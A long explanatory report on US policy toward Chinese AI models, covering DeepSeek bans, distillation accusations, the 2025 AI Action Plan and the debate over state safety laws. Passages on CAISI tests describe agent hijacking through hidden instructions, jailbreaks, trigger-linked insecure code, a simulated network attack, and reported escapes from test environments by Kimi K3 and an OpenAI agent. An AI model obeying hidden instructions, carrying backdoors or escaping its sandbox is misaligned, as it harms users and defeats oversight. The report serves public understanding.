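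Associated Press' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reported that R1 raised fears in Washington that China was catching up despite the chip controls. The app also raised concerns because it sent users' questions to servers in China and did not answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025) reported that a senior American official later concluded that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services.

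### Bans on government use

Agencies and states acted before Congress did. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states, including Texas and Virginia, also barred it from their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, likened the concerns to those behind the federal ban on Huawei equipment and described the response as remarkably fast.

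| Measure | Date | Sponsors or issuer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device bans | From January 2025 | Individual agencies and states | Adopted |
| Hawley's ban on AI trade with China | January 2025 | Hawley (R) | Not law |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | Gottheimer (D), LaHood (R) | Not law |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Moolenaar (R), Krishnamoorthi (D); in the Senate, Scott (R), Peters (D) | Not law |
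| DeepSeek ban in the 2026 defense act | December 2025 | Congress | Law, Pentagon only |
| Order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | In force |

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would apply the device bans across the federal government. The related Senate bill covers DeepSeek's app and any successor from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill would probably not cover another company's product built on DeepSeek's weights.

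The broader No Adversarial AI Act would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews risks in government purchasing, to list AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use a listed model without an exemption from Congress or the White House budget office. A developer could get its model off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controlled it.

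Congress has not passed that bill, but a 2018 law already lets the same council recommend excluding a supplier. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, used that law to order civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. He issued the order on 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reported. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued their own orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law is applied to one supplier at a time, so the orders do not cover Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi models.

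Mullin's order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Contractors that find such products in their government work must report them within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). His main argument for the order was that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the authorities can demand it. That is a good reason to ban the app, but it does not apply to a copy of the model running on an American server. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* pointed out that some of his other privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

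Hawks have also asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, joined other Republicans in the request, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) explained that from 30 June 2027 the Pentagon cannot buy goods or services that include a listed company's products. A listing could therefore pressure defense suppliers that use Chinese models in their own software.

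Josh Hawley's bill goes much further than any of these. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and joint AI research with China. Its penalties come from export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Critics feared that Americans could commit a crime by downloading R1.

### The evidence against DeepSeek

The House Select Committee said in an April 2025 report that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States has barred from its phone market. The committee also said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on subjects such as democracy, Taiwan and human rights, that it had probably copied from American models, and that it used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

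The committee had strong evidence that user data went to China, since DeepSeek said in its own privacy policy that it kept the data there. The evidence about China Mobile was weaker. A security company had found code in DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, but researchers who tested logins from North America did not see this happen. The report did not show that Chinese officials had read Americans' questions, though Chinese law would let them ask for the records.

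CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published a more careful evaluation that September. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results from 19 benchmarks:

- **Hijacking:** An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey. Some sent phishing emails or passed on login details, all in a simulation.
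- **Jailbreaking:** An attacker words a request so that the model ignores its training to refuse. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests and the American models 8%.
- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.
- **Cost:** One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

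These results are good evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were a poor choice for an agent with access to a company's email. None of the reported tests looked at where users' data goes, so they provide no evidence about data risk. The censorship test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, so it shows little about a model that a company uses to write code or answer customers. Users can also reduce the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions about subjects like Tiananmen Square.

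A backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, would be harder to find. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write insecure code when it is given a trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its tests, rising to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of political training, but it is still a reason to be careful with Chinese models in sensitive systems, even on American servers.

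### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI has since tested several more Chinese models, and its results on security are less one-sided:

| Published | Model | Security and safeguards | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported |
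| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Resisted all public hijacking attacks, but helped to develop software exploits | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Attempted cyberattacks when asked | Not reported |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that not all Chinese models shared DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though American closed models held up better against attacks that CAISI developed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

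Newer results favour DeepSeek on price. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the most alarm. British and American testers gave it access to a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off some of the safeguards found in the public versions. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Moonshot later released K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi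 K3 completes simulated network attack* confirmed.

In an August 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan (Khanna 2026). The office had also lost two directors since April. Khanna is softer than most hawks on chip sales, but here he asked for tougher scrutiny of China than the administration was providing. He also cited reports that K3 had escaped an outside group's test environment and reached the internet. That is a serious failure, although an OpenAI agent did much the same in July.

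### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce answers like the teacher's. If the teacher's outputs include its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers' terms of use forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

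In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. Anthropic said the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company Washington has restricted most.

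Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to Congress on 24 June. It said people at Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts to get 28.8 million answers from Claude between 22 April and 5 June, a period of 45 days. The average for each account was modest:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 answers a day

Many honest customers use Claude more than that, which is partly why these campaigns are hard to spot. A developer has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts, such as activity that never stops at night.

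The counts do not measure how much the student models learned. An anonymous source close to Anthropic told the New York Post that China was six to nine months behind but would be more than 18 months behind without distillation. Nobody outside the companies can check that estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in it. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company used distillation in July to argue for tighter chip controls, which are relevant because a student model still needs chips for its own training.

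The administration has mostly responded with warnings. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of theft on an "industrial scale", and Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported the administration's promise to act. In September NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The three security agencies advised American developers to check identities more closely and to consider secretly sending suspects to weaker models or altering their answers. These secret measures could also hurt customers whom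 developers wrongly suspect.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible. As of November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company for distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

In April, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that Moolenaar was co-sponsoring Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider putting them on the Entity List or using a 1977 emergency-powers law against them. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. An Entity List designation would not stop Americans from downloading a company's models, because the list only restricts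 exports. The emergency powers could go further by forbidding transactions with the company.

China rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's answers, though it had trained its models on web pages that contained some. Critics of the American companies say that those companies trained their own models on pirated books and other people's websites. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not address the claim about fake accounts.

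### Why open-weight models are hard to ban

A government can block an app or a website, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can copy, rename and modify them. Enforcing a ban on a Chinese model would mean searching private servers or relying on companies to report themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks a ban could violate the First Amendment because the weights are freely available online, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

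The TikTok cases suggest how courts might treat such a ban. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the 1977 law exempts "informational materials", a category that might include published weights. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress against TikTok because of the data the app collected. Congress could probably use the same argument against DeepSeek's app, but the argument would be much weaker against weights run on an American server that sends no data to China.

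A ban would also affect many American businesses. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb later said it mostly used American models and ran the Chinese ones through American providers. Anysphere built a model for its coding tool, Cursor, on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks.

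Nobody knows how common the use of Chinese models is across the economy. In October 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were Chinese. But large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share is probably smaller overall than on OpenRouter.

Moolenaar and Garbarino began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. In a July letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that such models could offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their November report recommended prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but it did not call for a general ban, according to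 Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration is considering the milder step of requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

### Hawks, open-source advocates and safety advocates

Hawks fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI. The danger is mainly that a company will need the next version of a Chinese model, since Beijing cannot switch off a version the company has already downloaded. Moolenaar and Garbarino concluded that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Open-source advocates agree and want American developers to release better models. Unlike the hawks, they oppose bans, which would deprive start-ups and researchers of models they already use.

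Safety advocates share the hawks' dislike of distillation. A copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and Hansen argued that stopping distillation would give American developers more time to make their own models safe. But many safety advocates object to powerful open-weight models from any country. CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to Kimi. An American open-weight model as capable as Kimi K3 would please hawks and open-source advocates, but safety advocates would see it as adding to the problem. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

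Outlook India reported that by July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models. Such limits may settle part of the argument, because they would reduce American companies' use of future Chinese models without a new law from Congress. They would not affect the weights that Americans have already downloaded.

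## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, a 28-page plan for federal AI policy. China hawks, chip sellers and safety advocates all liked parts of it, partly because the administration used "winning" to mean both denying China advanced chips and having the rest of the world buy American ones.

Dean Ball, then a White House adviser and now at OpenAI, was the plan's main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, who had been a hawk in the Senate. The launch event's two hosts also came from different camps: the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with China hawks in Congress, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks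 co-hosted.

### The race in each pillar

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The Moon landing was an obvious finish to the space race, but the plan contains no test for when the AI race is over, so almost any measure that helps an American company can count as progress.

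The first of the plan's three pillars is innovation. The administration argued that American companies had to develop and spread AI faster than their competitors, so agencies should find and repeal rules that slow them down. It wanted to encourage open-weight models because American ones could become the standard that businesses and researchers abroad build on. It also wanted the government, especially the armed forces, to use more AI. Federal agencies, it said, should buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", a demand that has little to do with China.

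The second pillar covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. The administration said American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. That exaggerates the American problem, because US generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980. But China's has grown far faster. The administration proposed exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power plants from closing early. Solar and wind make up most of China's new capacity, yet the plan's section on the grid does not mention them. That section favours "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when they need them. The race with China was a reason to build more power plants, but domestic politics probably had more influence on which kinds the administration favoured.

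The third pillar, diplomacy and security, contains most of what hawks wanted. The administration proposed location checks to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern" and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. It also proposed using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule to put pressure on allies that supplied China with what American companies could not. The same pillar includes a programme to sell American AI abroad and a promise to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

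Trump signed three executive orders that day. One sped up permits for large data centres, another created the export programme, and the third applied the ideological neutrality test to the models that agencies buy. The orders did not carry out the plan's proposals on chip tracking, model testing or biosecurity, which remained recommendations.

Treating AI as a race with China would also have justified some measures that the administration left out. The plan proposed training American electricians and technicians, but not admitting more foreign researchers, which the National Security Commission on AI had considered important for staying ahead. It did not propose talks with China about AI accidents. It also did not discuss AGI or superintelligence, an omission that a commentary in Insurance Journal (2025) criticised.

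### What safety advocates gained

Safety advocates got several things they had asked for. The White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a research programme under DARPA covering interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does) and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). The administration justified the research on military grounds, arguing that commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake.

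The plan gave a similar reason for having CAISI test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Because American models are ahead, it said, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have later.

On biosecurity, the administration wanted to require institutions with federal research money to order DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Suppliers would compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The government would enforce the rule instead of accepting suppliers' word. The administration also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Separately, it recommended adding AI failures to the government's existing playbooks for cybersecurity incidents.

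MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed most of these among the proposals that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, had sent the administration. In its comment that March, ARI (2025) had defended the government's testing institute on national-security grounds, arguing that the institute could warn the White House about biological and cyber dangers and evaluate foreign models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also recognised some of its own ideas in the plan. The overlap shows that safety advocates could get much of their agenda into a document about beating China if they described it as defense. It does not prove that these groups persuaded anyone, because hawks had their own reasons to want foreign models tested.

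They got the parts that would not slow American companies down. CAISI would test models in partnership with developers, but the plan gave it no power to stop a release. The DNA rule would cover federally funded institutions but not privately funded buyers.

The passage on state laws was much less welcome. The administration wanted agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and to give less to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. It also wanted the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. It promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" but did not define them, so a state could not easily tell which laws might cost it money. Safety advocates saw this as a serious threat because Congress had passed no safety rules of its own and states were trying to fill the gap. ARI's *Seven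 Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* praised the interpretability research but warned that the funding threat could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, and that the neutrality test could alienate Democrats.

### Denying chips and selling them

The plan's third pillar contains both meanings of winning. In the section on exports, the administration called it "an unforced error" to leave foreign demand unmet, because those countries would turn to America's rivals. In the section on export controls, it called denying adversaries computing power a matter of national security. The two policies are compatible on paper, since the U.S. can sell chips to friendly countries while withholding them from adversaries.

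In practice, promoting exports of American chips conflicts with keeping them from China. Chips in Malaysia or the Gulf can end up serving Chinese customers through smuggling or remote access, so each sale there gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) another data centre to watch.

The other conflict is over China itself, because the argument that a country unable to buy Nvidia's chips will turn to Huawei applies to China more than to anywhere else. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made this argument a week before the plan came out, when he defended the renewed H20 sales by telling CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

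A chip sale can increase American market share in China while reducing the American lead in computing power. If American developers had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and Nvidia sold China enough chips to double the Chinese total, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would rise but the American lead would fall from tenfold to fivefold. Someone who thinks the race is about who trains the most powerful model first should oppose the sale, while someone who thinks it is about whose technology the world uses could support it, provided that the sale really does hold Huawei back.

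The official statements leaned towards the second meaning. Even Rubio, in a statement from the White House (2025), wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". The export order that accompanied the plan, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), also aimed to have American AI "adopted worldwide". The plan did not settle which chips China could have. In December 2025 Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China but withheld Nvidia's best chips.

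### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Hawks liked the plan's export-control proposals but were already fighting the administration over sales of the H20 chip to China. John Moolenaar had written to Lutnick on 18 July to object to the sales. The plan promised to tighten controls while the administration was loosening the one that hawks cared about most.

Technology companies were pleased. Jensen Huang told the audience at the launch that President Trump was America's unique advantage. Anthropic commended the research on interpretability and control, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*, but it criticised the H20 decision and wanted to require developers to disclose how they test their models. Its position was close to the hawks' on chips and to safety advocates' on disclosure.

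China published its own plan three days after the American one. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The 13-point plan called for open-source development, help for poorer countries, shared technical standards and a central role for the United Nations. It also called for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats.

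The Chinese plan competed for many of the same customers, though it did not describe AI as a race. China had excellent free models and too few chips, so it had good reason to favour open source and to complain about technological monopolies. Safety advocates who want an agreement with Beijing could cite the passages on risk, though nothing in the plan bound China to limit its own developers. Hawks could point out that international bodies were where the White House had just promised to oppose Chinese influence.

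Many governments would prefer not to depend on either the United States or China for AI. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Cameron Kerry wrote that the American export drive would strengthen the push for "sovereign AI", the effort by places such as Europe and India to benefit from AI while keeping control of it.

### The export programme

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2025), and the department did so that October. Companies form a consortium and offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The packages must comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025).

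Choosing the packages took much longer. Applications opened in April 2026, and by July the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, had received 78. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. They have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, because some companies lead several consortia, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then "AI" in the programme's name had become "SI", for "Super Intelligence", though the packages contain ordinary commercial products.

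American diplomats offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a menu, and the government gives consortium members faster decisions on export licences and priority referrals for federal loans (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Members do not receive a contract. On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies pursuing a particular deal. These companies do not have to supply the full stack.

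Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first selections give some reason to worry that it is approving such deals. Salesforce, for example, says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. The programme would achieve more by winning buyers who would otherwise choose Huawei or Alibaba, but nobody has yet shown that it has done so.

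According to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, on the day the department announced the consortia, it also issued the BIS rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, which formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule. The department was now both helping companies sell chips in Southeast Asia and requiring licences for sales to several countries there.

### What the administration had carried out by late 2026

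In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33, some of which may involve secret work. The Wilson Center counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public document, programme or similar output, whether or not that output had achieved anything.

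| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres | Two projects in a fast-track process; no proof yet of shorter waits |
| Data centres on federal land | Energy Department chose four sites; none finished by August |
| More AI in the armed forces | Over 1.5 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil |
| Export packages | 33 consortia named; no public loan commitments by August |
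| Tests of frontier models | CAISI published several evaluations |
| Stricter DNA screening | No new enforcement system made public by August |
| Pressure on state AI laws | Executive order in December 2025; Justice Department task force in January 2026 |

GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports the Pentagon's figure for GenAI.mil, which gives military staff AI tools for drafting, research and programming. The figure shows that many people have tried the tools, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

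Safety advocates have had mixed results. The three CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center cites all concern Chinese models. These are useful to hawks, but safety advocates also want the government to test American models before release. That became the subject of a separate order in June 2026. The Wilson Center did not find the new biosecurity enforcement or the information-sharing between DNA suppliers that the plan called for. The administration moved faster against state AI laws, where it could act through the Justice Department without new technology or international agreements.

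Hawks have also had to wait for tighter chip controls. The plan only asked agencies to "explore" location checks on chips, while Congress moved to require them. In February 2026, two House committee chairmen were still asking for controls on chipmaking components, seven months after the administration proposed them. The Wilson Center wrote that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. That seems right about equipment but not about chips, since the January 2026 rule on the H200 was a major change, though one that hawks opposed.

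In June 2026 the administration went beyond its plan by temporarily using export controls to limit foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model, after Anthropic's partners found ways around the model's safeguards. The plan had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but had not suggested restricting a particular American model. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, thought the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient, but found that the White House's handling of AI security had departed from the plan and created uncertainty in the market.

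## The argument that regulation would let China win

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often say that it would let China win the race. Technology companies, the White House and some hawks have used this argument against state laws and federal bills since 2024. It depends on four premises:

1. The race is close enough for a small loss of speed to cost the United States its lead.
2. Safety rules would slow American developers appreciably.
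3. China's developers would not bear similar costs.
4. Coming second would be dangerous.

The second premise depends heavily on a bill's details, because publishing a safety plan takes a developer far less time than getting permission to release a model.

### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, protect the model's weights from theft and keep the ability to shut the model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, writing that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead of state ones. Two former Pentagon officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber, supported it on national-security grounds, and Weber stressed the danger of an adversary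 stealing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires disclosure.

The argument about China then became an argument for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, said a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but not all 99 opposed it, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who is tough on China, led the effort to remove it, and Josh Hawley had opposed it from the start. Republican leaders tried again with the defense bill for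 fiscal 2026 and failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounted.

In November 2025, President Trump warned that China would easily catch up if the United States did not adopt a single federal standard. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which described the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that some of Trump's own supporters joined Democrats in opposing the order.

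### Election spending

Industry groups took the same message into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's safety law for frontier models. The group's leaders said state laws like his would give China a chance to win.

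Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which Brad Carson helped start. Some of the group's first advertisements supported Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium, and Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska hawk who wants tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Candidates could therefore get money from opposite sides for promising to beat China. The industry's spending did not make Congress friendlier to preemption, though many other issues decided those elections.

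### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have set federal safety rules and, for three years, blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported it, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She was arguing for one set of rules, which could still be strict, since the draft would have made the largest developers pay for independent audits every six months.

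Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Obernolte said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was also working on a bill, with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Thune said Congress could do this "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

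In mid-September, after several AI executives had called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the danger of AI as a hoax. He wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". But neither the FRONTIER Act nor Thune's bill contained a moratorium, so Johnson's best-known use of the argument was against a much stronger measure than the ones before Congress. Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to Kight's *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026).

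The Democrats' victory in November has changed the bills. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues. Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

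### Who uses the argument

A politician's position on selling chips to China is a poor guide to whether he uses China to argue against regulation:

| Politician | Chips for China | Safety rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Trump (R) | Allowed H200 sales | Opposes new rules, citing China |
| Johnson (R) | Backed limits in the 2026 defense bill | Wary of rules, citing China |
| Cruz (R) | Opposed Biden's worldwide limits | Cited China against state laws; open to a federal bill |
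| Hawley (R) | Would end AI trade with China | Wrote a federal testing bill with a Democrat |
| Hickenlooper (D) | Uneasy about sharing any technology | Wants safety rules like those for aircraft |

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world" and wants limits on systems that improve themselves (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

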